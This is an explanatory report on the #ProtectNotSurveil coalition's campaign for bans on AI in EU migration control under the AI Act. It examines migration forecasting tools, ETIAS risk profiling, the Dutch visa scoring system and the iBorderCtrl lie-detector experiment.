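# ProtectNotSurveil's demands for bans on AI in EU migration control

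## The coalition, its demands and the AI Act

#ProtectNotSurveil is a coalition of digital-rights, migrants' rights and anti-racism organisations that campaigns against surveillance technology in European Union migration control. It works on behalf of "people on the move", its term for migrants, asylum seekers and refugees whatever their legal status. The coalition formed around a single law, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), and asked lawmakers to ban four uses of AI: forecasting that helps authorities stop people from moving, risk scoring of individuals, emotion recognition and "lie detectors", and remote biometric identification (such as live facial recognition) at borders. Lawmakers adopted none of the four bans in the form the coalition wanted.

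### How the AI Act sorts uses of AI

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk in its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021): unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Article 5 of the AI Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, called "prohibited practices", apart from exceptions listed in the article.

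The Act allows high-risk systems and lists many of them by area in Annex III, where point 7 covers migration, asylum and border control. Suppliers must manage the risks of these systems, check the quality of their data, document how they work and design them so that a person can oversee them. Suppliers mostly certify their own compliance. Under the scheme in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal, remote biometric identification was the only Annex III use that needed an outside assessor.

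The AI Act places few or no duties on providers of other AI systems. Chatbot providers, for instance, must ensure that users are told they are dealing with a machine, and providers of spam filters have no duties.

A system's risk tier depends more on its purpose than on its technology. In its examples for point 7, the European Commission treats software that rates the plausibility of an asylum seeker's story as high-risk, while a chatbot that helps the same person find the right form falls outside the list. Slides from the Commission's home affairs department, *Rules on migration, asylum and border management in the AI proposal*, rate chatbots as low-risk because an applicant given a wrong answer would "only" be disappointed at having to correct the application. This seems to understate the harm a botched visa application can do.

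The tier also determines what a critic has to prove. If Article 5 bans a use, the critic only has to show that an authority is doing it. If the use is high-risk, the authority may go ahead, and the critic has to show that it broke one of its duties or some other law. The Commission's proposal stated that the high-risk label doesn't make a use lawful, and that data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights may still forbid it. But somebody has to bring that case, probably one system at a time. The AI Act gives critics very few grounds to challenge systems below the high-risk tier.

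### How the coalition formed

The coalition began as a working group inside a bigger campaign. In 2020, before the Commission had published a draft of the AI Act, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, started to coordinate civil society groups that wanted to influence the law. Four of the organisers described what followed in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*. They saw that migration needed its own team, and built one on the research of Petra Molnar, a Mozilla fellow who had written the report *Technological Testing Grounds* for EDRi. The working group collected cases of harm from AI in European migration control, drafted joint amendments and lobbied for them. Statewatch, which monitors policing and border policy in Europe, wrote a briefing, *A clear and present danger*, to go with the amendments.

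At the end of 2021 the coalition was still fairly loose, with ad hoc meetings and no fixed membership. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, gave two reasons for giving it more structure. Migration turned out to be relevant to nearly every part of the AI Act, from transparency duties to the role of industry. Policymakers, and some people in the digital-rights field, also kept telling the group that migration was not a digital-rights issue.

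In December 2022 the group published its demands as an open letter, Access Now's *Joint statement*. Access Now drafted it with EDRi, the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM) and the Refugee Law Lab at York University. A press release from that month, Access Now's *EU AI Act Must Protect All People, Regardless Of Migration Status*, put the number of signatories at 163 organisations and 29 individuals. The published list has 165 numbered entries for organisations because two appear twice. The signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International, sea-rescue groups, sex workers' associations and a British union of app drivers and couriers.

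The coalition took its present name when the same four organisations launched a website on 9 February 2023, while European Parliament committees were negotiating what Article 5 should ban. Access Now's announcement that day, *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move*, listed all four bans. In its own announcement, *#ProtectNotSurveil* (2023), EDRi asked for only two, on individual risk assessment and on forecasting used to stop migration, although it criticised lie detectors elsewhere on the page.

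By the time of the interview, after the Act had passed, a core group of four people steered the coalition. Chloé Berthélémy represents EDRi, which contributes its knowledge of Brussels and its reach. *Meet Europe's largest digital rights network shaping EU tech policy* (Fernandez, 2024) reports that EDRi has over 50 member organisations and 20 years of experience in EU technology policy. Rodelli represents Access Now, which also researches the companies that supply border technology. Alyna Smith represents PICUM, a network of NGOs that work for the rights of undocumented people. PICUM connects the coalition to groups that see how identity checks affect people without papers. Chander, who worked at EDRi when the campaign launched, now directs the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice. She argues in the interview that border surveillance is inseparable from racism and that talk of "technical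 fixes" hides this.

Beyond this core, the coalition includes NGOs and a few academics. One member, the Border Violence Monitoring Network, collects testimony about pushbacks, in which authorities force people back across a border without examining their claim to protection. PICUM's *European Parliament endorses protections against AI in migration* reports the network's count of 38 testimonies since 2018, covering 1,076 people, that mention a drone before an illegal pushback. A camera drone need not use AI, so these accounts are better evidence about surveillance in general than about the systems the AI Act covers.

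### What the December 2022 statement asked for

The statement has four parts. The first asks for four additions to the list of prohibited practices:

- Predictive analytics "when used to interdict, curtail and prevent migration". These systems forecast where irregular migration will happen. The drafters feared that authorities, often in countries outside the EU, would use the forecasts to stop people before they could reach Europe and claim asylum.
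- Automated risk assessment and profiling, meaning software that judges whether a particular person is likely to break the law or threaten security.
- Emotion recognition, including "lie detectors", along with systems that sort people into categories by their biometric data.
- Remote biometric identification at borders and in and around detention facilities.

The second part of the demands would extend the high-risk list to biometric identification systems such as mobile fingerprint scanners, surveillance systems such as scanning drones and thermal cameras, and predictive analytics for migration generally. Forecasting would therefore be banned when authorities use it to block movement and classed as high-risk otherwise, for example when a government plans how many reception places it will need. The distinction makes sense in principle but would be awkward to enforce, because the same forecast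 can go to a reception agency and to a border patrol, and nothing in the software shows which of them will act on it.

The third part concerns the EU's own databases. Article 83 of the Commission's proposal limited the Act's application to AI in the large-scale IT systems that member states share, such as Eurodac (asylum seekers' data), the Schengen Information System (police and border alerts) and ETIAS (the pre-travel screening of visitors who need no visa). It exempted any AI component that entered service less than a year after the Act began to apply, unless a later change in the databases' own laws significantly altered the component's design or purpose. The drafters put the planned capacity of these databases at over 300 million records and called the exemption a double standard that gave people weaker protection because of their migration status.

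The coalition's last demands would require authorities to carry out and publish a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system, and to register every use of AI in migration in a public EU database. People affected, or public interest organisations acting for them, would gain the right to receive an explanation, file a complaint and obtain a remedy.

### Bans against safeguards

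In three of these four parts, the coalition accepts the Commission's scheme and asks for more of it. In the fourth, the demand for bans, it departs from the scheme. Its central claim is that some risks "will never be fixed by technical means or procedural safeguards".

The drafters have different reasons for saying that each system should never be used. They call lie detectors pseudo-scientific, and experiments can test whether the technology works. They object to risk scoring because it pre-judges people on factors outside their control, and higher accuracy would not answer that objection. More accurate forecasting could even be worse in their view, since it would help patrols intercept more people who have a right to claim asylum.

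The demands also rest on a broader argument, which is more about migration policy than about AI. In the interview, Berthélémy describes the technology as enabling "an inherently violent and discriminatory system". If that is right, no amount of documentation or human oversight will help, because the system would do harm even when it works as planned. Someone who thinks border control is legitimate in principle will not accept this argument, and will want evidence about each kind of AI system before agreeing to ban it.

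Unlike the coalition, the EU institutions started from the premise that high-risk AI should be allowed if regulated. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission wrote that high-risk systems are "permitted on the European market subject to compliance with certain mandatory requirements". Yordanka Ivanova of the Commission's AI Office put it more bluntly in slides for a 2024 talk, *Relevance of the AI Act for the security and border management*: "Permitted, but requirements to ensure AI is safe and trustworthy". The reasoning is that AI brings real benefits, that most of its dangers come from bad data, opacity or missing supervision, and that the law can require suppliers to fix these problems.

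Member states took the same position. The Council, where national governments sit, agreed its negotiating position on 6 December 2022. In the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the Czech minister Ivan Bartoš called that position a "delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights. The governments changed the rules for law enforcement to protect confidential operational data, "subject to appropriate safeguards". Their position has changed little since. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence in Migration, Asylum and Border Management* (2026), a discussion paper dated 13 March, the Council's presidency wrote that the benefits of AI "must however be reconciled with legal obligations and the mitigation of risks". It also asked governments, as a question for discussion, whether any areas of migration management should stay free of AI.

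The home affairs slides show more practical motives alongside this principle. The department wanted "a nuanced approach" in which only some of its applications would count as high-risk. It also wanted to limit disclosure of the AI that police and border authorities use, reduce their administrative burden, and keep the large databases on schedule. The slides suggest that the department responsible for migration saw the safeguards partly as a burden to minimise, which is roughly what the coalition suspected.

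Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president, promised in the European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021) that the rules would intervene "when the safety and fundamental rights of EU citizens are at stake". Most people on the move are not EU citizens. A press quote is weak evidence of the law's scope, and the proposal itself covered risks to any "natural person", but it is easy to see why campaigners worried about whom the law was meant to protect.

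### From proposal to law

As an EU regulation, the AI Act needed the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council. Each adopts a position on the Commission's proposal, and their negotiators then agree on a common text in private. Two parliamentary committees endorsed many of the coalition's demands on 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted its position in June. The coalition lost most of those gains in the negotiations with governments, which ended in a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

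Smith said she was proud of what the coalition had achieved in Parliament but called the final text "a disappointment in many ways". In its statement on the vote, EDRi's *A dangerous precedent*, the coalition blamed pressure from member states, law enforcement and the security industry. According to Statewatch's *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, a body of national police officials called the European Clearing Board worked extensively to weaken the Act's safeguards, and police forces have claimed credit for many of the exemptions.

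The final text addresses one of the coalition's concerns, but only in a recital, which explains the law and is not binding on its own. Under Recital 60, member states should not use AI to get around the Refugee Convention or to infringe non-refoulement, the rule against returning people to a place where they face persecution or serious harm. The coalition had wanted binding prohibitions in Article 5.

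The Act's practical effect now depends partly on how the Commission interprets it. In February 2025, as the bans began to apply, the Commission published guidelines on prohibited practices. On 19 May 2026 it published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which give examples of what does and doesn't belong on the high-risk list. Neither document binds a court, and the second was published as a draft for consultation, so its examples could change. In the March 2026 paper, the Council presidency wanted these guidelines to avoid "unintended burdens on practitioners". The high-risk duties will apply later than planned because the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them in July 2026.

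### The coalition after the AI Act

The coalition has since moved on to other laws. In April 2024 it issued a joint statement against the EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum, a package of laws that includes an expansion of Eurodac to take fingerprints from children as young as six. In February 2025 it published an analysis of a planned reform of Europol, the EU's police agency, which it expects to increase surveillance of migrants. Access Now called on the EU in June 2025 to withdraw a proposed regulation on deportations.

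Its newest project is *Digital Borders Exposed*, an online mapping tool that Rodelli (2026) announced in November. Users can search it by place of deployment, type of technology, political purpose or the EU law that permits the technology. Coalition members from Access Now, EDRi, PICUM, the Border Violence Monitoring Network, the University of Warwick and the Catalan federation Lafede wrote the content, with feedback from migrant-led and sea-rescue groups and money from a Warwick policy fund. It is openly a campaign tool, and on the home page the coalition promises to show how the technologies "will harm us". It is therefore more useful for finding out which systems exist, and under what law, than for judging how much damage they do. In 2022 the coalition asked for an official register that would show which systems exist, but under the final Act migration authorities enter their high-risk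 systems in a non-public section of the EU database.

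## Forecasting migration and scoring individual travellers

The coalition's first two demands are about prediction. A forecasting tool estimates how many people will arrive from a country, while an individual risk assessment estimates whether a particular traveller will overstay or pose a threat. Lawmakers put individual risk assessments on the high-risk list and left forecasts almost unregulated.

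### How a forecasting tool works

ITFLOWS, an EU-funded research project, developed the EUMigraTool between 2020 and 2023 to predict how many people of a given nationality would seek asylum in a given EU country. Both its builders and its critics have written about it. Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos (2024), in *Developing AI predictive migration tools to enhance humanitarian support*, explain how the tool's one-month forecast works.

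The tool draws on two public sources. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, publishes monthly figures on asylum applications by nationality, sex and age, but with a delay of two to three months. GDELT, a project that monitors news media worldwide, supplies recent headlines about each country of origin. Software translates the headlines into English, deletes country names and media brands, and keeps only the nouns, verbs and adjectives. A topic model then groups words that tend to occur together and calculates each topic's share of a country's news. A small neural network combines these shares with past asylum figures and estimates the coming month's applications as a range. The headlines help make up for the delay in the asylum figures because if fighting breaks out in Mali, for example, the news changes that week.

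The builders wanted to help NGOs prepare. If the tool predicts that 100 to 150 people will arrive in Italy from Mali and that 60% will be women, an NGO can arrange enough beds and order the right supplies.

They report "up to 80% accuracy", which is a ceiling and says little about a typical forecast. To test the tool, they ran it on past data for seven countries of origin and eight destinations, and calculated the median relative error for each pair:

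median of ( |actual − predicted| / actual )

If 200 people applied in a month and the tool predicted 150, the error for that month is 25%. The builders consider a median error of up to 20% very good and anything above 40% extremely poor. The tool did well on busy routes, but the numbers on the quietest routes were too small to judge it. The builders chose the median to reduce the effect of outliers, but in migration the outliers are the sudden surges that everyone wants to predict. If surges are rare, a tool could miss every one and still have a low median error.

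The EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, has a more elaborate forecasting system. *Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale* (Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin, 2020) describes how it combines news events and past applications with Google searches in countries of origin (for "passport" or "Germany", for example), irregular crossings counted by the EU border agency Frontex, and the share of applicants who receive protection in each destination. The system fits a separate model to each pair of origin and destination countries using only the previous 12 months of data, so it can drop factors that no longer help predict applications.

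In a simulation covering April 2017 to September 2019, the agency's forecasts for Syrians applying in Germany were off by 7% on average, compared with 15.2% for a standard method that only extrapolates from past applications. This flow was Europe's largest for most of the period, so smaller ones are probably harder to predict. The model also tended to lag briefly behind abrupt changes, which limits its value as an early warning.

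The agency's stated purpose is similar to that of ITFLOWS. In its press release, the EUAA (2022) said the model would help member states process claims quickly and fairly, prepare reception places, and see where they might need the agency's staff. The agency was still presenting its early-warning system to officials in November 2025, according to EMN Luxembourg's *Summary Workshop Forecasting and new technologies* (2025).

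### Reception or interception

The coalition worries most about interception outside the EU. If Turkish or Libyan patrols turn a boat back, no EU state has to examine the asylum claims of the people on board. The 2022 statement published by Access Now describes such countries as "gatekeepers of Europe's borders".

This kind of gatekeeping can be very effective. In March 2016 the EU and Turkey agreed to end irregular migration from Turkey. Carammia and colleagues report that irregular crossings by Afghans fell from about 26,700 a month in the year before the deal to about 1,430 a month in the year after. Some of those who no longer crossed would presumably have qualified for protection. But governments struck the deal before either forecasting tool existed, so it is better evidence of what they want to do than of how much forecasts would help them do it.

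Members of the coalition applied the argument to the EUMigraTool while the AI Act was under negotiation. Access Now's *Open letter to the ITFlows Consortium* accepted that the builders meant the tool for humanitarian use, but warned that authorities could use its predictions to block border crossings. The signatories also thought forecasts would encourage officials to see whole groups as a threat. They believed that Europe treats migrants badly because it criminalises migration, and that better information about arrivals won't change that.

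There were some grounds for suspicion. *Predicting migration flows with artificial intelligence* (2022), an investigation by the French non-profit newsroom Disclose, drew on two internal reports by the project's ethics board. The board warned that governments might use the data to "create ghettos of migrants" and that the tool could help to identify people with irregular status and punish them for it. Frontex supplied data to the project and in 2021 singled it out for its operational potential. An analyst at the Danish Refugee Council, who sat on the tool's user board, feared that states would respond to its forecasts with "more barbed wire".

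The project's coordinator, Cristina Blasi Casagran, told Disclose that nobody would misuse the software and that it would help people by directing resources to the places where they arrive. The project also objected that the two reports were only drafts. Neither the investigation nor the open letter documents a case in which an authority used the tool to stop anyone. The tool predicts monthly totals for whole countries and cannot predict where a boat will land, so it would not have been much help to a patrol at sea. It might be more useful to a ministry deciding whether to ask Tunisia for more patrols.

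The evidence of benefit is also fairly thin. Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos surveyed the 17 NGOs on the user board, and most expected the forecasts to help them line up interpreters and legal advice, or ask funders early for a bigger budget. Others said that a month was too short to respond, and the builders added forecasts for three to five months ahead. These expectations come from organisations that helped to design the tool, and nobody measured whether asylum seekers received better reception.

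### Can a ban depend on purpose?

The coalition wanted to ban forecasts only if they were used to block migration, and to classify the rest as high-risk. Access Now's statement gives a sensible reason for the high-risk classification: if a government underestimates arrivals, people may find no reception place and no official to hear their asylum claim.

Under the AI Act, the provider usually defines a system's purpose. A company selling forecasts could therefore escape a ban based on purpose by writing "reception planning" in the manual. Lawmakers could prevent this by banning the use itself, regardless of the stated purpose. But a regulator would then have to prove that an authority sent out a patrol because of the forecast, when last summer's figures could have led to the same decision.

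The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems deals with a similar problem, since many surveillance systems can serve both sea rescue and border control. It treats a system intended for both as a border-control system. This works reasonably well for high-risk status, because rescuers can keep their system if its provider meets the duties attached to that status. Under a ban, the same rule would prohibit reception forecasts along with the harmful ones. It would also clash with the EU's asylum and migration management law, which requires the Commission to publish a yearly projection that includes expected arrivals by sea.

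The coalition's members did not keep to the distinction. The EUMigraTool was about as close to a purely humanitarian forecast as anyone is likely to build, and access was limited to approved NGOs, yet in the Access Now letter they asked the consortium to withdraw it. If the possibility of misuse is enough reason to withdraw a tool, they are in effect demanding a ban on all migration forecasting, which is a coherent position but not the demand in the 2022 statement.

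Limiting who receives a forecast would be easier to enforce than judging why they want it, although excluded users could still get similar information. Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos denied policymakers access to their tool but published its main trends for them every six months. The underlying data are public, and their survey of existing tools lists forecasts by Frontex, the Belgian federal police and several governments. Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos refused to merge the tool with government systems because they feared this would open it to other users. A merger with the Danish Refugee Council's forecasting tool did not go ahead because the charity lacked the capacity, and the project went on hold.

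The coalition won neither of its demands on forecasting. In its March 2024 statement, published by Access Now, it complained that the final Act neither bans forecasting used to facilitate pushbacks nor lists forecasting tools as high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidance confirms that a system that anticipates flows, or even finds "possible irregular migration networks at an aggregate level", stays outside point 7(b) of Annex III as long as nobody can identify individuals from the results. The guidance does not address how the authority will use the forecast, which was the point of the coalition's demand.

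### How ETIAS will screen travellers

Individual risk assessment starts with a named person. The largest planned example is ETIAS, the pre-travel check for visa-exempt visitors such as British and American tourists. Its legal basis is Regulation (EU) 2018/1240, which sets out the following steps:

1. The traveller fills in an online form with their identity, passport, address, education and type of job. They also answer questions about serious convictions, stays in conflict zones and past orders to leave a country.
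2. The central system compares the form with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, with a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or serious crime, and with a set of risk indicators.
3. If nothing matches, the system grants the authorisation automatically. If something does, this is a "hit", and staff at Frontex check whether it really corresponds to the applicant.
4. Confirmed hits go to officials in a member state, who review the application by hand. They can ask for documents or an interview.
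5. The officials grant or refuse the authorisation. They must give reasons for a refusal, and the traveller can appeal.

The coalition objects most to the risk indicators. Article 33 of the regulation describes the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". An indicator combines characteristics such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. Frontex staff set the indicators based on risks that the Commission defines, partly from statistics on which groups of travellers have overstayed or been refused. A person can therefore get a hit just for resembling people who overstayed.

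ETIAS has not started yet. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) reports that it had no launch date in mid-October 2026 and attributes the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new register of border crossings. *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026) describes a launch in 2026 as unlikely. ETIAS will not screen most people on the move, because they would need a visa. But a 2021 reform of the EU's visa database provides for similar risk indicators for visa applicants, who are a much poorer and more vulnerable group.

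### Discrimination and the presumption of innocence

Access Now's statement calls risk profiling "inherently discriminatory" and says it violates the presumption of innocence. Two main safeguards in the ETIAS regulation address these objections. Article 33 forbids risk indicators based only on sex or age, and any based on information revealing race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinion, disability or sexual orientation. Officials also have to assess the person individually and may never refuse an application automatically because of a risk indicator.

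The limits on sensitive data are weaker than they look, because nationality and city of residence remain available and together can reveal a good deal about ethnicity. Past refusals also feed into the indicators, so if officials look harder at one group and refuse more of its members, the statistics will appear to confirm that the group is risky. But immigration law has always treated people differently by nationality, beginning with who needs a visa, so anyone who accepts visa lists will need a further reason to reject risk indicators. The best one is probably secrecy, because visa lists are public but a traveller cannot look up whether "men under 30 from this city" is on the list of indicators.

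The presumption of innocence is harder to use in court, because in EU law it protects people charged with an offence, and a travel check is not a criminal charge. It has more force as a moral complaint, because the applicant is judged by what other people did.

Human review helps only if reviewers are willing to overrule the system, and a risk score can make them suspicious of an applicant before they open the file. In 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *NRC* revealed that the Dutch foreign ministry had been scoring short-stay visa applicants since 2015, using characteristics that included nationality, sex and age. A high score sent the application to an "intensive track" with more checks and longer waits. The ministry's data protection officer had warned internally about discrimination. The ministry defended the system by saying that staff made every decision, but that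 doesn't help an applicant who is already under extra suspicion because of their nationality. The accuracy of such scores is also hard to check, because nobody can observe whether refused applicants would have overstayed.

The EU's Court of Justice examined a comparable system in June 2022. In case C-817/19, the Belgian human rights league challenged the rules under which airlines give passenger data to police, who compare them with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" for terrorism and serious crime. The judges noted that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers found at least five out of six automated matches to be wrong. Supporters of human review can point out that the reviewers caught these errors, but most of the people the software flagged had done nothing to justify it.

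The Court upheld the passenger-data law but interpreted it narrowly. Because the criteria must be fixed in advance, police may not use self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The judges reasoned that if nobody can explain why a program flagged someone, that person can't challenge the result effectively. The ruling concerns passenger data, so it does not directly bind ETIAS, but its reasoning rests on rights that also apply to ETIAS. It would be a strong argument against a version of ETIAS that changed its own indicators without human review. It is much less relevant to software that suggests new indicators for Frontex staff to approve, which seems the more likely way for machine learning to enter ETIAS.

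### Why the existing bans rarely apply

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act already bans a kind of risk scoring similar to what the coalition wanted banned, but the ban doesn't cover most migration systems. It applies only to predictions that a person will commit a crime, and only if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits.

The first condition is that the system must predict a crime. Overstaying a visa is often only an administrative matter, and carrying an infectious disease isn't an offence. Some countries, including Germany and Italy, treat irregular entry or stay as a crime, so lawyers there may be able to argue that the ban applies. The second condition is that the prediction must be based "solely" on profiling. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, the ban does not cover customs software that predicts smuggling, because the software also uses facts about the goods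 and the importer's record, and an official reviews the result. A border agency could probably avoid the ban in the same way by adding a watchlist match to the profile. However, the guidance says the ban may cover tools that are claimed to detect "criminal intent" in a traveller's gaze or speech.

The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) might also apply. It covers systems that rate people over time on their behaviour or characteristics, if the rating leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The Commission's guidance discusses software that ranks visa applicants by nationality "and similar proxies" and sends some groups to an intensive track, which is very close to the Dutch case. It says the ban applies only if the software amounts to general scoring of social behaviour across contexts. This looks narrower than the Act, under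 which disproportionate treatment is enough even in a related context, so a court might well disagree with the Commission.

### When a statistic becomes a score

Most individual scoring therefore falls under point 7(b), which lists AI that assesses the security, irregular-migration or health risk posed by a person who wants to enter or has entered a member state. Under the European Commission's test, the point covers a system if it is meant to produce a score, category or flag for an individual that can influence decisions such as entry, detention or return. Human review does not change this classification. The provider cannot use the Act's exemption for minor tasks, because it excludes systems that profile people.

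The guidance uses an example about overstays to show which systems are high-risk. An AI system analyses historical data to find how often travellers overstay by route and season. Suppose it reports a rate of 6% on one route in summer, against 1% overall. The system is not high-risk, because this statistic describes a group. A separate program then applies a simple rule that flags anyone taking that route in summer for extra checks. The program isn't AI, so the Act would not cover it on its own. But once an authority connects the two to assess named travellers, the guidance treats them as one high-risk system. Otherwise, any provider could avoid the rules by splitting its product in two.

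The invented figures also show why the coalition objects to the practice even when the statistics are right. The route is six times as risky as the average, but if 1,000 people take it, the program flags all of them, including the roughly 940 who will not overstay.

The asylum agency's migration forecasting model is not on the high-risk list because it uses Google searches from a whole country. If a border authority used a system to infer from one traveller's searches that they planned to migrate irregularly, the European Commission would class that system as high-risk, but not normally as prohibited.

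Some of the guidance's other examples are less reassuring. An AI system is high-risk if it flags a car because its journey took unusually long and identifies the driver as a migration risk. It is not high-risk if it flags only the car for a technical inspection, even when border guards then routinely check the passengers, for whom the two cases may feel much the same.

ETIAS seems to be high-risk, at least if AI helps to produce its indicators. The guidance lists software that flags people during travel authorisation using "indicators based on certain trends and screening rules", which closely matches ETIAS. AI in the EU's large databases has a later compliance date than other high-risk systems. If Frontex staff write the indicators from ordinary statistics, ETIAS may contain no AI in the legal sense, and the AI Act would then not regulate its profiling.

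## Lie detectors, emotion recognition and remote biometric identification

The other two bans the coalition demands concern software that analyses people's bodies, usually their faces. Emotion recognition is meant to infer what someone feels or intends, and remote biometric identification is meant to establish who they are. The AI Act bans both in some settings, but most border uses remain legal.

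### How iBorderCtrl judged honesty

Europe's best-known border lie detector came from iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from September 2016 to August 2019. The EU paid the full cost of €4,501,877.50, according to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*. The partners included the Hungarian police, the Polish and Latvian border guards, universities and technology companies. Their *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published in the EU's research database CORDIS, describes pilots in Hungary, Latvia and Greece.

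The project aimed to shorten queues by moving part of the border check online. Before the trip, travellers uploaded their passport and answered questions from an animated border guard while a webcam filmed them. At the border, a human guard scanned the traveller's QR code, checked their fingerprints and face, and saw their honesty score on a handheld device.

The lie detector inside the system, Silent Talker, came from Manchester Metropolitan University. Its developers, O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, explain how it works:

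1. Small neural networks find the head and eyes in each frame of the video.
2. Further networks work out the state of each feature, such as whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed.
3. The software summarises 38 of these measurements over one second of video.
4. Another network gives that second a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).
5. The software averages the scores for each answer. An average of −0.05 or below counts as truthful, +0.05 or above counts as deceptive, and anything in between is "unknown".

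The developers assume that stress, mental effort and attempts at self-control affect the face, but they don't specify which signs indicate lying. The network learns patterns from recordings of people lying and telling the truth. The "unknown" band covers only a twentieth of the scale, so a small change in the average can change an answer's classification from truthful to deceptive.

### The experiment behind the 75% figure

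O'Shea and colleagues tested the system on 32 people (their abstract says 30). Fifteen packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday items and answered 13 questions truthfully. The other 17 received a false name and an invented relative. An assistant hid a forbidden item, such as soap powder representing drugs, in their luggage, and they had to lie about it to a picture of a border guard.

The developers first mixed the one-second slices from all the interviews and tested the network on slices it had not seen, of which it classified about 97% correctly. But it had been trained on other slices of the same interviews, so it could succeed partly by recognising the person. For a fairer test, they trained it on 30 people and tested it on the other two, one liar and one truth-teller. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs, and accuracy fell to 73.66% for liars and 75.55% for truth-tellers.

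The network's accuracy varied widely around those averages, with 100% on several people but only 10% on one of the liars. With nine results per group, a rough calculation puts the margin of error at 26 percentage points either way for liars and 19 for truth-tellers. The software probably did better than chance, but the experiment can't establish how much better.

It is also unclear whether the software was detecting lies. Only the liars had to remember an invented life story, so the network may have picked up the effort of remembering. Of the 32 participants, 22 were white Europeans, although the system was meant for travellers from outside the EU. The developers acknowledged that they needed a larger and more diverse sample.

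In The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), a reporter describes trying the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software judged four answers false and gave her a score of 48 out of 100. A Hungarian policeman told her that she should undergo further checks because of the result, but nobody carried them out. She saw the result only after filing a data access request.

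One false alarm is weak evidence about the error rate. If the software judges each honest answer correctly 75% of the time, it would make four mistakes in 16 answers on average. If the errors are also independent, only about 1% of honest travellers would get through 16 questions without the software marking an answer as a lie.

The project never published detailed results from its pilots, which could have settled how well the system works. Official accounts of the pilots also conflict. In the European Commission's *Parliamentary question* (2020), a written answer to the European Parliament, the Commission relayed the project's assurance that only its own staff had taken part in the trials. It added that the project "did not envisage the piloting or deployment of an actually working system". This account is hard to reconcile with the reporter's test, or with the "extensive piloting tests"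 in three countries that the partners describe in the CORDIS report.

### What 75% accuracy would mean at a border

Suppose the system really is 75% accurate for liars and truthful people alike. As an illustration, imagine that 10,000 travellers use it and 100 of them are lying:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Truthful | 2,475 | 7,425 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,550 | 7,450 | 10,000 |

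Only 75 of the 2,550 people flagged, or about 3%, are lying. The software catches most of the liars, but there are so many honest travellers that even a modest error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

The system would beat picking people at random, since 3% is three times the rate of liars among travellers in general. But guards would have to question a quarter of all travellers, even though the project was meant to shorten queues. The result also depends on the invented share of liars. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were lying, 25% of those flagged would be liars. With 100 liars, the software would need to be 99% accurate for half of its flags to be right.

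### The lawsuit over the documents

Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's Research Executive Agency for the project's documents. In January 2019 the agency released some and withheld others to protect the partners' commercial interests. The EU's General Court partly annulled that decision in December 2021, because the agency had not examined the whole request and had released too little. Breyer appealed, seeking the release of more documents.

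The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal on 7 September 2023, in case C-135/22 P. According to De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, he accepted that some documents were commercially sensitive but argued that the public had an overriding interest in checking the science and the effect on fundamental rights. The judges held that public funding alone does not create such an interest.

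The Court of Justice did find two errors in the General Court's reasoning. The General Court had counted it in the agency's favour that EU institutions and governments could request some of the results, but they would have to keep those results confidential, so the public still could not see them. It had also relied on the partners' legal duty to respect fundamental rights, but the Court of Justice said this duty did not prove that they had complied with it. Neither error changed the outcome, because both concerned side arguments.

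*Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, a press release by Patrick Breyer, presents the ruling as a victory, although he lost. His lawsuit did force the release of dozens of heavily redacted documents, but mostly through the earlier judgment. AlgorithmWatch later obtained a few more and found that the agency had blacked out the passages outsiders would most need to judge the system, those on false positives, stigmatisation and profiling.

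### Is it pseudoscience?

In Access Now's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move*, the 2022 statement of demands, the coalition objects that AI lie detectors reinforce "racialised suspicion" of people on the move.

The developers' main defence is that the software only supports the decision of a guard, who sees the score along with the documents and fingerprints. They also point out that people are bad at spotting lies. Wasiq Khan, one of the developers, argues in *Detecting Deception* (Communications of the ACM) that the relevant clues "cannot be observed by humans easily", so a machine may do better.

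O'Shea and colleagues themselves dismissed rival methods, writing that voice stress analysis performs no better than chance and that research on micro-expressions (fleeting expressions of strong emotion) provides no persuasive case for using them at borders. They claimed that Silent Talker avoids these problems because it combines many tiny movements and needs no theory of what any of them means.

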